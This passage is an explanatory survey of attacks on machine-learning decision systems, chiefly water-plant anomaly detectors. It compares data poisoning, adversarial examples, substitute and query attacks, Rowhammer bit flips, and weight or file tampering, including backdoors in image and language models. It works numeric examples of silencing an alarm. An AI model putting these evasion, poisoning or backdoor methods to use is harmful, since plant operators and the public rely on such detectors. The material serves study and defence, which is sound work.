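# Attacks on the data of machine-learning decision systems compared with attacks on the model

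## The two kinds of attack and how to compare them

A machine-learning decision system is a series of steps that uses a trained model to turn data into an action. The model is a program whose internal numbers (its parameters, or weights) come from fitting past examples, not from rules that a programmer wrote. Such systems filter spam, raise alarms in waterworks, read road signs for cars and score loan applications. Adversarial machine learning is the study of how to attack and defend them. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) traces the field to work in 2004 on spam filters, which a sender could get past by changing a few well-chosen words. It grew quickly after 2014, when researchers found that altering an image too slightly for a person to notice could make a deep neural network misclassify it.

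A *data-level attack* changes the training data, the live inputs or the stored records, and doesn't require knowing the model's parameters. A *model-level attack* either uses the model, or a substitute for it, to calculate an input, or alters the model itself through its weights, its files or the updates that go into it. Manipulating the data may be more effective, as one common-sense view holds, since it seems to need less skill and less access. This is hard to test because published experiments give the two kinds of attacker very different powers.

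### One decision in a water plant

In a small plant with a storage tank, for example, a sensor measures the water level and sends its reading to a programmable logic controller (PLC), a rugged computer that opens valves and stops pumps. The PLC passes its readings over a network to the supervisory system, known as SCADA, and a server called the historian stores them. An engineer trains an anomaly detector on the stored readings. The detector is often an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses readings and then reproduces them, with little error when they are normal and a large error when they are abnormal. If the error on new readings exceeds a threshold, an alarm appears on the operator's screen, and the operator decides what to do.

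An attacker can carry out a data-level attack at the sensor by swapping the device, reprogramming it or sending a false signal down its cable. The controller and the detector then receive the same false value, so a false water level misleads the alarm and also changes what the pump does. *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai, 2020) focuses on this attacker because sensors are spread over a wide area, while the controller is in a guarded place.

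An attacker on the network between the controller and SCADA alters only the copy of the readings that goes to the detector, while the controller still works from the true values. *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems* (Erba, Taormina and colleagues, 2019) studies this position. The simplest attack from there is a replay attack, which is also data-level and sends old, normal readings in place of the current ones.

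The historian is a slower route for an attack. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways its records can be corrupted. Readings from an attack period can be archived as "normal" operation because someone missed a label or merged two exports carelessly, or someone can change stored values without changing the number of records. If an attacker does either deliberately, it is data poisoning, the corruption of training data so that the resulting model makes errors. In this crude form, it is a data-level attack. False sensor readings can also enter the archive without anyone tampering with the archive itself. Plants retrain their detectors because equipment and demand change, so a spoofed reading may later become a training example. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational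 Technology*, official guidance from CISA and the Australian Signals Directorate for operators of critical infrastructure, lists process models that drift over time among the risks to manage.

An attacker can tamper with the software that trains the model. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016), in *SoK*, call this "logic corruption" and regard anyone capable of it as very powerful and hard to defend against. Logic corruption is a model-level attack, and so is overwriting the file of weights that training produces. Several plants can also train one detector together through federated learning, in which they exchange updates to its weights but keep their readings private. A participant can then send corrupted updates, which is called model poisoning.

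An attack on the threshold can be model-level or data-level. In the detector that Erba and colleagues attacked, the threshold is the 99.5th percentile of the reconstruction error over the training data. An attacker who edits the threshold in a configuration file makes a model-level change. A data-level attacker can raise it without opening that file, by adding enough abnormal readings to the training data.

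The operator is the last link in the chain. An attacker who controls the operator's screen can suppress the alarm or show the tank as normal. A false display belongs with the data-level attacks because the operator is part of the decision system and acts on what the screen shows. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, instead leaves attacks on the surrounding platform to ordinary cybersecurity. The same chain applies to a hospital or a bank, where patient records and application forms replace the sensors.

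### Attacks that sit on the line

Adversarial examples are hard to classify. They are inputs that an attacker has changed slightly, using a calculation on a model, so that the model gets them wrong. Because they arrive as data, NIST lists the capability behind them as "testing data control". That classification helps in deciding where to put a guard, but it is poorly suited to judging whether an attacker does better by exploiting the model or by ignoring it, because the attacker needs the model, or a substitute that imitates it, to know which small change to make. Adversarial examples therefore count as model-level, while a crude false reading counts as data-level even if it arrives through the same channel.

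Optimised poisoning is harder to classify. Kravchik and colleagues assumed an attacker with full knowledge of the detector, including its parameters and retraining schedule. One of their two methods works backwards through the training steps to calculate how changing a poisoned reading would change the final weights. The attacker alters only sensor values but uses the model to choose them. By the definition above, this is a model-level attack carried out through training data. Copying recorded attacks into the archive of normal operation involves no such calculation, so it remains a data-level attack.

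Concealed sensor readings are even harder to classify. The white-box attacker of Erba and colleagues, who has full knowledge of the detector, tries out values against its calculations until the error drops below the threshold, which is clearly a model-level attack. Their black-box attacker, who knows nothing about the detector's internals except that it uses deep learning, records normal traffic, trains an autoencoder on it, and passes the abnormal readings through that autoencoder to bring them closer to normal. This attacker never needs the detector's parameters, which suggests a data-level attack. But the detector is also a network trained to reproduce the plant's normal readings, so the autoencoder is very like a substitute for it, though Erba and colleagues distinguish their method from building one. Either label is defensible, but the choice affects the comparison. Calling the method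 data-level makes data-level attacks look cleverer than anything a saboteur with a recording could manage, while calling it model-level makes model-level attacks look as if they need very little knowledge. It seems safest to leave the method out of both categories and to keep the word "crude" for falsification that involves no model calculation.

### What the attacker touches, knows and wants

Biggio and Roli describe an attacker's knowledge as four items, $\theta = (D, X, f, w)$, where $D$ is the training data, $X$ is the set of features (the measured quantities that the model takes as input), $f$ is the learning algorithm with the objective it minimises, and $w$ is the trained parameters. A white-box attacker knows all four. A gray-box attacker typically knows the features and the type of algorithm, and must collect similar data and train a stand-in model. Biggio and Roli argue that even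 a black-box attacker knows something. Someone who attacks a malware detector knows that it inspects programs, and needs some idea of which changes to a program the detector will pick up. An intruder at the water plant who has never seen the detector can guess that a tank alarm depends on the tank's level.

None of the four items specifies what the attacker can change. NIST lists that separately, as six capabilities: control of the training data, of the model, of the inputs at run time and of the source code, the ability to send queries to the model, and a limit on whether the attacker controls labels as well as examples. *Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems* (Bitton, Maman and colleagues, 2021) divides a working pipeline into fifteen components and also lists access and knowledge separately. A person can have either one without the other.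 For example, a data scientist may know every weight in the model but have no way to alter a reading, which a contractor working on the equipment can do without knowing that the detector exists.

*When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* (2018) uses the term "leverage" for the set of features that an attacker can modify. In its tests of a calculated evasion attack, success fell significantly when the attacker could not modify some features, but there was no loss above a certain level of leverage. Erba and colleagues further divide access into reading and writing. For example, an intruder with a wiretap may be able to read every sensor in the network but falsify only those of one substation. Their black-box method worked less well when the attacker could read only the sensors it could falsify.

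An attacker may also have different goals: to cause one chosen error, such as making a car read a stop sign as a speed limit, to degrade the whole system until it is useless, or to hide an event. Biggio and Roli class general degradation as a violation of availability, and the other two fall under violations of integrity. In a plant, hiding an event is the more worrying goal. *Physics-Attested Federated Learning* (Nijsse, Su and colleagues, 2026), which reports attacks on detectors that several water facilities train together, sets general degradation aside because routine monitoring of the model's validation error exposes it.

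### Measuring the damage

Suppose a test record covers 10,000 minutes, 1,000 of which contain attacks. Forty of those 1,000 minutes are from a tank overflow that the attacker has poisoned the detector to hide. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

| Measure | Before poisoning | After poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| Attack minutes caught, of 1,000 | 800 | 768 |
| False alarms, in minutes | 100 | 60 |
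| Recall | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| False-negative rate | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| Precision | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| F1-score | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Recall on the overflow alone | 36 of 40 = 0.90 | 4 of 40 = 0.10 |
| Attack success | – | 32 of 36 = 0.89 |

Recall is the share of real attacks that the detector catches, and the false-negative rate is one minus recall. Precision is the share of alarms that are genuine. The F1-score combines the two as $2PR/(P+R)$, where $P$ is precision and $R$ is recall. In the example, the F1-score stays the same because a more tolerant detector also raises fewer false alarms, even though it now hardly ever catches the one event that mattered. Nijsse and colleagues measured this pattern in practice. With plain averaging of the plants' updates, four data attacks cut recall on the targeted events by 6.0 to 8.6 percentage points, but the overall F1-score did not fall.

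Attack success needs the most care, because each author chooses what to divide by. The table divides by only the overflow minutes that the detector caught before the poisoning. Dividing by all forty would credit the attacker with four minutes that the detector missed anyway. The difference is small here but would be large with a weak detector. One of the eleven detectors that Ozbek and colleagues tested, an isolation forest, missed 42% of attack records before anyone had tampered with its training data.

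Their study also uses a single heading for results measured in different units. Ten of the detectors score one record at a time. The eleventh scores windows of thirty records and treats a window as an attack if any record in it is one, so a "false negative" is a missed record for the ten and a missed window for the eleventh. A low false-negative rate also isn't enough to show that a detector works well, because a detector that flags everything has no false negatives.

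### When one attack is "more effective"

Even with the measures fixed, a claim that one attack is more effective than another has a definite meaning only if it specifies the attacker's access, knowledge and budget (the share of data, sensors or permitted change that the attacker controls), the chance of detection and the physical consequence. Erba and colleagues show this with data from WADI, a water-distribution testbed in Singapore. Before any concealment, the detector's recall was 0.68. When the attacker controlled all 82 sensors, crude replay and the white-box calculation, which is the model-level attack, each reduced recall to 0.07. When the only change was to limit the attacker to the sensors attached to one controller, replay left recall at 0.64, while the white-box calculation reduced it to 0.12.

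Differences in whether attacks must evade detection can skew a comparison just as much. In the setting of Kravchik and colleagues, only readings that raise no alarm are used for retraining, so the attacker must introduce the poison gradually to get it past the detector it is meant to corrupt. Ozbek and colleagues put attack records straight into the training archive, where no detector screens them. Both are poisoning attacks, but comparing their damage without accounting for this difference would unfairly favor the second.

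A comparison of attacks should also consider their physical effects. Kravchik and colleagues give the example of an attacker who reports a very low water level in a full tank until it overflows. The number of minutes a detector misses doesn't measure this kind of harm, since little may happen in many missed minutes and the tank may overflow in just a few. Similarly, *FRAME* (Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai, 2025) scores risk by combining an attack's feasibility in a particular deployment, its success rate in earlier experiments and the severity of its impact, because success rate alone is a poor guide to which threat deserves attention first.

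Budgets cause the most trouble because they often look equal when they are not. For example, in an archive of 10,000 labelled records, each with readings from 50 sensors, an attacker who flips 5% of the labels makes 500 labels completely wrong and leaves every reading intact. An attacker who lowers every tank-level reading by 5% makes all 10,000 of those readings slightly wrong and leaves the other 49 sensors' readings alone. The first 5% is a share of the records and the second is the size of the change to each reading, so the two budgets are not equivalent.

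Neither percentage alone determines the harm. If the pump stops when the reading reaches 3.9 metres and the rim of the tank is at 4.0, a reading that is 5% too low would keep the pump running until the water reached about 4.1 metres, so the tank overflows. With the cut-off at 3.5 metres, the same falsification causes no overflow. The harm from flipped labels depends largely on the model. In *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026), flipping 20% of the labels on a set of handwritten digits lowered a simple linear classifier's accuracy by about seven points, while a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, stayed comparatively stable.

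Attacks are hard to compare even within a single experiment. Ozbek and colleagues run all their attacks at the same nominal budgets of 1%, 3%, 5% and 10%. For injection, a 10% budget means adding attack records equal to a tenth of the clean pool, which makes them about 9.1% of the final training set. For noise, it means altering a tenth of the existing records, typically by about 0.15 of each feature's standard deviation. Injection did far more damage, surely in part because it adds whole foreign records, while noise makes only small changes to genuine ones. Ozbek and colleagues warn that their result for noise holds only at that magnitude.

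Biggio and Roli recommend repeating each attack at increasing strength and plotting the model's performance at every step, which they call a security evaluation curve. This works well when the strength of both attacks is measured in the same unit, but it is unclear what the horizontal axis should measure when comparing a flipped label with a shifted reading. A fairer test in that case is to fix what the attacker can reach, such as the sensors behind one controller for one day, and compare the most damage that the crude method and the calculated one can each do with that access.

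## Model-level attacks through computed inputs and altered weights

An attacker with a copy of a detector can calculate how much each reading contributes to its output and choose the smallest changes that prevent an alarm. An attacker who can run a program on the same computer as the detector may be able to corrupt the weights without changing the readings. These attacks require very different kinds of access, and knowing the model helps some of them far more than others.

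### Calculating a small change to the input

A training program repeatedly adjusts a neural network's weights to lower the loss, a number that measures how wrong the output is. It chooses each adjustment using the gradient, which gives the rate at which the loss would change with a small change to each weight. To make an adversarial example, an attacker holds the weights fixed, computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, and changes the input in the direction that raises the loss.

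The fast gradient sign method does this in a single step. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, define it as

$$x' = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\right)$$

where $x$ is the original input, $y$ its correct label, $\theta$ the weights, $J$ the loss, and $\epsilon$ the most that any one input may change. The sign function discards the size of each gradient and keeps its direction, so every input moves by exactly $\epsilon$, up or down.

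Suppose a linear detector reads four sensors. It multiplies each reading by a weight, adds the products and a constant, and raises an alarm if the score is above zero. The weights are $(2, -1, 3, -2)$. During an attack on the plant, the score is 0.6, so the alarm sounds. The attacker can change each reading by at most 0.1. Because the correct label is "attack", the loss rises as the score falls. The method therefore lowers the readings with positive weights and raises those with negative weights.

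| Sensor | Weight | Change to reading | Change to score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | −0.1 | −0.2 |
| 2 | −1 | +0.1 | −0.1 |
| 3 | 3 | −0.1 | −0.3 |
| 4 | −2 | +0.1 | −0.2 |
| Total | | | −0.8 |

The score drops by 0.8, from 0.6 to −0.2, and the detector misses the attack. The drop equals $\epsilon$ times the sum of the weights' absolute values, or $0.1 \times 8$. No other set of changes within the same limit lowers the score further, because the method is exact for a linear model.

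An attacker without the model would know the readings and could pick $\epsilon$, but would lack the four weights and the score of 0.6. The signs of the weights matter most, since they determine which way to move each reading. Guessing them would probably fail, because only two of the sixteen possible combinations of up and down bring the score to zero or below. An attacker who also knows the sizes of the weights and the current score can calculate that changes of $0.6 / 8 = 0.075$ are enough. Without that information, the attacker has to make larger changes than necessary and can't be sure they will work.

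The model is this valuable to an attacker only because the changes are limited. An attacker who could lower the third reading by 0.3 would cut the score by 0.9 and silence the alarm without calculating anything, if they guessed which reading to falsify.

The calculated attack also gets stronger as the number of inputs grows. With 400 sensors whose weights have the same average size of 2, a change of 0.00075 to each would remove the same 0.6. Random noise doesn't accumulate like this, because its positive and negative changes mostly cancel. Goodfellow and colleagues used this argument to explain why images, which have thousands of pixels, are so vulnerable. They made the image classifier GoogLeNet mislabel a picture by changing each pixel value by 0.007, about the smallest step an ordinary 8-bit image can record.

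Their explanation assumes that deep networks behave almost linearly, which is disputed. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that, in networks made up of many linear pieces, an image and its adversarial version did not lie on the same piece. The networks were also less linear in the direction of the attack than in a random direction. The attack works in practice either way, but the calculation for the four-sensor detector is only a rough guide to deep networks. Attackers therefore often use projected gradient descent, which takes many small steps and recalculates the gradient after each one.

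In 2014, the one-step method made one network misclassify 89.4% of handwritten digits, with $\epsilon$ set to a quarter of the range from black to white. People can still read digits altered that much, though the change is visible. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) cites error rates of 63–69% on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, for changes of 2 to 32 on the 255-step scale of pixel brightness.

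### Changing only a few inputs

An intruder in a plant may control three sensors and be unable to touch the other fifty, so a method that moves every input slightly is of little use. The saliency-map attack of Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, makes larger changes to fewer inputs. It calculates how each input affects each of the network's outputs, where $F_j$ is the probability that the network gives to class $j$. If the attacker wants the network to choose class $t$, the saliency of input $i$ is

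$$S_i = \frac{\partial F_t}{\partial x_i} \cdot \left| \sum_{j \neq t} \frac{\partial F_j}{\partial x_i} \right|$$

provided that raising the input makes class $t$ more likely and the other classes, taken together, less likely. Otherwise the saliency is zero. The attacker changes the inputs with the highest saliency, recalculates the map, and repeats until the network gives the wanted answer or the changes reach a set limit. A second version of the map finds inputs to lower.

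With the four-sensor detector, the attacker would change only the reading of the third sensor, which has the largest weight, lowering it by 0.2 to bring the score to zero.

Papernot and colleagues first tried the idea on a tiny network with two inputs, trained to output 1 only if both were 1. With the first input at 1, moving the second from 0.37 to 0.43 raised the output from 0.11 to 0.95. They then attacked a digit classifier and made it misread digits as the ones they chose in 97.1% of attempts, changing an average of 4.02% of the 784 pixels, or about 32. Each altered image took less than a second to make. The attacker needed the network's structure and weights but none of its training data.

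Computing power is seldom an obstacle to attacks like these. Meyers (2025), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, found that the time needed to generate adversarial examples often grows only in proportion to the size of the job, which gives attackers an advantage over defenders. Defenders can use the same calculations to train detectors. Mustafa, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Sample Generation for Anomaly Detection in Industrial Control Systems*, trained a detector on saliency-map samples made from the data of SWaT, a working water-treatment testbed in Singapore. The detector was 95% accurate in detecting real attacks that were not in its training data. That figure doesn't show how often the saliency-map attack would succeed against a water plant.

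### Attacking through a substitute

An attacker without access to the model can sometimes train a substitute, compute adversarial examples on it and send them to the target. This works because models trained for the same task often make similar mistakes, a property called transfer. Chakraborty, Alam and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences*, distinguish attackers who can gather data like the target's training data from those who have to query the target itself. An intruder who records normal traffic at a plant is the first kind of attacker, while a customer of an online prediction service is usually the second.

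*Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (Papernot, Jha and colleagues, 2016) showed what such a customer could do. The attacker submits a small set of inputs, such as ten images of each digit, to the target for labeling and trains a substitute model on the results. The attacker then finds the directions in which the substitute's output changes fastest, creates new inputs along them, and gets those labeled too. Each round brings the substitute's boundaries between classes closer to the target's. Random inputs did not work because they looked nothing like real data. The substitute network's layout mattered relatively little.

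The attack needed only the target's labels, not its probabilities or weights. In the 2016 tests, models hosted by MetaMind, Amazon and Google misclassified 84%, 96% and 89% of the adversarial examples. Papernot and colleagues had created these models through their own accounts, so nobody was watching for misuse. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) extended the approach to several other kinds of model and found that neural networks and logistic regression made good substitutes for all of them except decision trees.

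More recent results are less uniform. *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS* (2026) used one neural network as a substitute to generate adversarial examples, then tested them on several network intrusion detectors. The fast gradient sign method, projected gradient descent and a method called DeepFool transferred best. HopSkipJump and a version of the Carlini–Wagner attack had average success rates of 53% and 47%, with wide variation between targets. The saliency-map attack was among the weakest, probably because it relies on a few inputs that matter greatly to the substitute but may matter much less to another model. Its 97% success rate on digits in 2015 was for an attacker who had the target's own weights, so that figure doesn't show how well the attack works without them.

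A substitute can nevertheless be almost as good as the real model. *Quantifying and Prioritizing Stealthy Source-Manipulation Threats Against Multi-Source Anomaly Detectors* (2026) tested attacks on a hydraulic system in which the attacker controlled two data channels and tried to mislead one model without disturbing the anomaly detector that monitored it. With full knowledge of both, the attacker caused a median harm of 0.155 on a standardised scale. With substitutes of the same design, trained on as little as a tenth of the data or with independently trained weights, the median ranged from 0.058 to 0.156. With a substitute of a different design, it was 0.089. The effect on the detector was tiny in every case. Lacking the real weights could therefore reduce the harm by nearly two-thirds or not at all, depending on how good the substitute was. But the attacker controlled the same two channels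 in every test, so the results measure only how much knowledge of the models helps an attacker who already has access to the data.

### Questioning a live alarm system

Some attacks skip the substitute and search for a successful input by repeatedly querying the target. This is easy if the four-sensor detector reveals its score. The attacker raises one reading by 0.01, sees the score rise by 0.02, and learns that the reading's weight is 2. Five queries, one for a baseline and one for each sensor, give all four weights. If the detector shows only whether there is an alarm, the attacker has to search for the point at which the alarm stops and cross it repeatedly to locate it precisely.

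A wrong guess costs the attacker a small fee on a prediction service, but on a live alarm system it sets off an alarm, and an operator who sees an alarm switch on and off all afternoon will probably look for the cause. Querying would also be slow. A detector that scores one reading a minute can process at most 1,440 queries a day, so 5,000 queries would take about three and a half days, during which the state of the plant would keep changing. An intruder who controls only sensors may not see the results, since the alarm appears on the operator's screen. Papernot and colleagues, who had far better conditions for querying, also warned that large numbers of queries would be easy to detect.

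Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, argue that research on adversarial examples has assumed attackers have more knowledge and access than is realistic. They examine a published attack on a hospital system that flags suspicious access to patient records. The attacker is a doctor or nurse who opens one forbidden record and hides that request among others. The attack assumes full knowledge of the detection model, on the grounds that people can infer a model's details by querying it. Eykholt and colleagues ask how a nurse would get access to a security model run by the IT department, and how so many queries would go unnoticed.

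The attack also depends on knowing what everyone else in the hospital has been doing. With the complete access log, the attacker hid 77% of the forbidden requests and all of the covering ones. With part of the log, the figures dropped to 70% and 25%. Even a partial log holds far more than one employee would normally see. Eykholt and colleagues estimate that 30% of one week's log contains nearly 25,000 requests, whereas a doctor who sees 20 patients a day would observe about 140. A hospital employee with enough access to run the attack as published could probably bypass the detector altogether. This objection is weaker against an attacker who trains a substitute model on recorded data, because training it requires no queries.

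### Readings tied together by physics

An attacker can change one pixel of an image independently of its neighbours, but sensor readings must be physically consistent with one another. If water flows into a tank faster than it flows out, the level must rise, and two flow meters on the same pipe should give nearly the same reading. Ozbek and colleagues cite Erba and colleagues' work on water systems as evidence that such constraints make attacks on plants substantially different from ordinary adversarial examples.

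Checking related sensors against each other can limit an attack on the linear detector. Suppose that sensors 1 and 2 are meters on one pipe, that sensors 3 and 4 are meters on another, and that a separate check raises a flag if either pair stops moving together. The attacker can no longer lower sensor 1 while raising sensor 2 without being flagged. Lowering both by 0.1 changes the score by $-0.2 + 0.1 = -0.1$, and lowering sensors 3 and 4 together also changes it by −0.1. With changes of 0.1 per sensor, the attacker can now lower the score by at most 0.2 instead of 0.8, which leaves it at 0.4 with the alarm still sounding. To silence the alarm, the attacker would have to lower all four readings by 0.3, four times the change that was enough without the check.

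Plants also tend to have dozens or hundreds of inputs, while even a small photograph has many thousands, so an attacker has fewer small changes to add up. But the laws of physics limit which false readings an attacker can use only if the detector, a fixed rule or an operator checks whether the readings agree. An alarm that looks at a single sensor makes no such check, while an autoencoder trained on normal operation makes a partial one, since it learns which readings usually go together.

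*CITADEL* (2026), which describes a detector of radio jamming in industrial networks, reports one of the lowest attack success rates. In its tests, the attacker trained substitute models on similar data and could use only signals that a real transmitter could produce. The tests also included the distortion that a signal picks up on its way to the receiver. For several types of jamming, none of the 4,096 transferred examples escaped detection at any strength tested. Only one type sometimes escaped, about as often as the detector missed it without adversarial changes.

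Physical constraints explain only part of this result. The detector's outputs for jamming signals were so far from its alarm threshold that even the nearest adversarial examples were outside the permitted range of changes. A query-based method also evaded the detector more often than attacks that used its gradients, so low success by one family of attacks doesn't mean that all will fail. Physical constraints limit the changes an attacker can make, but an attacker who knows the model can still evade detection. In the water-distribution tests of Erba and colleagues, a white-box attacker needed the sensors of only one controller to make the detector miss most attacks.

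### Flipping bits in memory

An attacker can also damage the model while it is running. A computer holds the weights in memory as bits, each stored as an electrical charge in a tiny cell. Rowhammer is a hardware weakness that lets a program flip bits by reading some rows of memory so rapidly that cells in neighbouring rows lose charge. The program doesn't need permission to write to the neighbouring rows, but it must run on the same machine as the model and have its data next to the model's in memory.

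The effect of a bit flip depends on which bit changes. Many networks store weights as 16-bit floating-point numbers, which have a sign, an exponent that sets the scale, and a fraction that sets the precise value within that scale. Flipping the lowest bit of the fraction changes a weight by less than 0.1%. Flipping the top bit of the exponent from 0 to 1 multiplies the weight by 65,536, so a weight of 0.02 becomes about 1,311 and can overwhelm the effect of all the other weights.

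Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, were the first to do this on a separate graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip that runs most large networks. They found eight bits they could flip on an NVIDIA A6000 and tried four of them on five image classifiers. Two of the four flips changed the top bit of a weight's exponent. One such flip reduced the accuracy of the ResNet-50 network from 80% to below 0.1%, and the other four networks did no better. The other two flips changed the fraction and never lowered accuracy by more than a tenth of a percentage point.

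These are the worst results of 50 attempts per network, which took about half an hour, with the flip landing on a different weight each time. But eight attempts with a well-placed bit were enough to destroy over 99% of the accuracy on average. The attacker didn't have to know the value of any weight, but did have to share the GPU with the victim. The GPU's error-correcting memory also had to be off, and the victim had to use memory-management software that immediately reuses freed space. Two other NVIDIA GPUs, the A100 and the RTX 3080, showed no flips.

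NVIDIA's recommended defence, error correction, now looks much weaker. It repairs any single flipped bit in a small block of memory. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) describes an improved pattern of memory accesses that raised the number of flips on an A6000 from 16 per gigabyte to more than 114,000, so many that some blocks contain two or three at once. Error correction can detect a double flip but can't repair it, and a triple flip can pass as valid data. With error correction on, the attack crashed the GPU about once an hour and also let an ordinary user gain control of the system. Recovering from each crash can take up to 20 minutes on a cloud service, and an alarm system would miss any event in that time.

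### How much the attacker must know about the weights

Random damage to a large model usually has little effect. *Rotated Robustness* (2026) randomly flipped about three in every ten thousand weight bits of a small language model in each of 500 trials. The model broke down in 26 trials (5.2%) and stayed close to normal in most of the others.

Attackers who can read the weights do far more damage with far fewer flips. They calculate which bits would raise the loss most if flipped, using the same kind of gradient as for an adversarial example. *BitFlipScope* (2025) lists earlier results in which 13 chosen flips cut an image classifier's accuracy from 69.8% to 0.1%, and three cut that of the language model LLaMA 3 8B from 67.3% to zero. In *SBFA* (2025), a single flip pushed several language models below the accuracy of random guessing. The altered weight stayed within the normal range for its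 layer, so a check for extreme values would not reveal it. An attack can also work without test data or optimisation. In *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization* (2025), reversing the sign of one weight reduced ResNet-50's accuracy by 99.4%.

Most of these numbers depend on the assumption that the attacker can flip any bit, so they may overstate how much knowledge of the weights matters. Real memory has few cells that will flip, and their positions are fixed when the chip is made. *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* (Abumandour, Ramichetty and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this limit matters for quantised networks, which store most weights as small integers to save space. This makes them fairly resistant to random flips, but they still keep a few values at higher precision because rounding those would make the results unstable.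 In ResNet-18, a random flip among the high-precision values reduced accuracy by a median of 75 percentage points, while one among the ordinary weights typically had no effect.

The CoarseHammer attack can use a bit flip anywhere in the high-precision values. The attacker must know the network's structure, which earlier research has recovered by observing a running program, but needs neither the weights nor any test data. When every attempted flip succeeded, the attack reduced six image and audio classifiers and four language models to random guessing in 81.5–100% of runs. The median successful run needed at most 24 flips. In the same number of runs, up to 64 flips spread over all the weights left most models' median accuracy virtually unchanged.

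Abumandour and colleagues then simulated memory in which only one bit in a hundred million could flip. CoarseHammer succeeded in up to 84% of runs. Three rival attacks, two given all the weights and one given 90% of the weight bits, never succeeded, either because they needed particular bits that could rarely be flipped or because their flips did too little damage. When success required only a 10% relative loss of accuracy, one of the attacks given all the weights beat CoarseHammer in four of 24 comparisons. On a real server, CoarseHammer took about half a minute and brought the median accuracy of all ten models to within 2.2 percentage points of random guessing.

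Knowing the weights is therefore much less useful to an attacker who can't choose which bits to change. It also becomes less useful over time if the operator keeps retraining the model, because a list of critical bits goes out of date. Retraining doesn't change where the high-precision values are, though.

### Hiding one event instead of breaking the model

A detector reduced to guessing would raise false alarms constantly, and the operators would soon stop trusting it. Hiding one event is harder, because the model has to keep working for everything else. *Versatile Weight Attack via Flipping Limited Bits* (Bai, Wu and colleagues, 2022) treats this as an optimisation problem. The attack must change the answer for a chosen input, or for any input that carries a trigger pattern, while preserving the model's other answers. A model that responds to such a trigger has a backdoor. In *Don't Knock!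 Rowhammer at the Backdoor of DNN Models*, Tol, Islam and colleagues (2021) were the first to insert a backdoor through Rowhammer on real hardware; earlier work had only simulated the bit flips. According to *TFL* (2026), most bit-flip attacks on language models still degrade the output in general and cannot control particular answers.

Memory chips also differ, and hammering them flips bits that the attacker didn't choose. Roy, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ROBBIN*, first mapped the vulnerable cells of three memory modules from different manufacturers. They then placed the weights so that all the flips, wanted and unwanted, helped create the backdoor. On every module, about 90% of images with the trigger received the attacker's label, and accuracy on ordinary images stayed above 83%, compared with 90–94% before the attack. An earlier method that relies on one ideal flip did much worse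 on the most vulnerable module, where its success rate on one network was 66.7% and accuracy on ordinary images fell to 64.2%.

ROBBIN is a demanding attack because it requires full knowledge of the weights and the map of the memory. The altered weights account for only part of the 90% success rate. The trigger is itself a calculated input, a patch covering about a tenth of the image. When Roy and colleagues kept one network's weights away from the vulnerable memory, the trigger still fooled the network 62% of the time in the integer version and 49% in the floating-point version. On that module, the flips raised the trigger's success rate by 33 and 41 percentage points, to 95% and 90%.

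### Altered code, edited weights and tampered files

An attacker who can write to GPU memory can also alter the code that runs a model. In *GPUBreach*, Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) used bit flips to corrupt the tables that record which program owns which GPU memory, and could then read and write all of it. They changed a single branch in NVIDIA's cuBLAS library, which multiplies matrices for most neural networks. Accuracy fell from as much as 80% to zero, but the weights were unchanged, so comparing them with a clean copy would not reveal the attack. The same access let them copy a language model's weights, which would give an attacker the knowledge needed for a white-box attack. These tests had error correction off, which was the default setting at two cloud providers.

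Flips in memory are temporary. Roy and colleagues point out that reloading the model from disk restores the correct weights and removes the evidence, so an inspector who loads a fresh copy will find nothing wrong. Tampering with the model file survives every restart and spreads to every machine that loads the file, but it leaves evidence to inspect. The attacker needs permission to write to the file, either at the plant or along the file's supply chain, such as on the supplier's server or in the public repository from which an engineer downloads it. With that permission, the attacker can edit any number of weights without causing memory faults.

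The accuracy results for chosen bit flips apply here too, since a network's output doesn't depend on how a weight was altered. If one flipped bit can ruin a language model without producing an unusual value, so can one edited number in a file of several billion. Checking the file against the supplier's published digital fingerprint will expose any edit made after publication. The check doesn't help if the attacker edited the file before the supplier made the fingerprint, because the fingerprint will match the tampered version.

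Public models also help attackers who can't tamper with the original file. Anyone can download the weights and search for the critical bits, and the results may apply to other products built on the same model. *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs* (2026) tested this with language models that developers had reused inside systems that also interpret images. Flipping the same bits in the combined systems, with no new search, reduced accuracy by at least half in the configurations tested. A company that keeps its finished model secret may therefore still be vulnerable if it started from a public one.

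## Poisoned training data

Training computes a model's weights from data, so an attacker who can write to that data can change the weights without access to the model file or the machine that runs it. Crude poisoning, such as mislabelling some records or adding records that don't belong, requires no knowledge of the model. An attacker can also calculate which records would do the most harm, or poison the data so that the model errs only when a chosen signal is present.

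### Wrong labels and extra records

In label flipping, the attacker changes the recorded answer, for example from "attack" to "normal", but not the readings. Random flipping is inefficient because most similar records still have the right labels. Papernot and colleagues describe experiments on support vector machines, which separate two classes with a boundary. An attacker flipping labels at random had to change about 40% of them to degrade the model. Starting with the records that the model classified most confidently did comparable damage with 30%. But this attacker had to know the learning method, because measuring the effect of each candidate record required training a new model.

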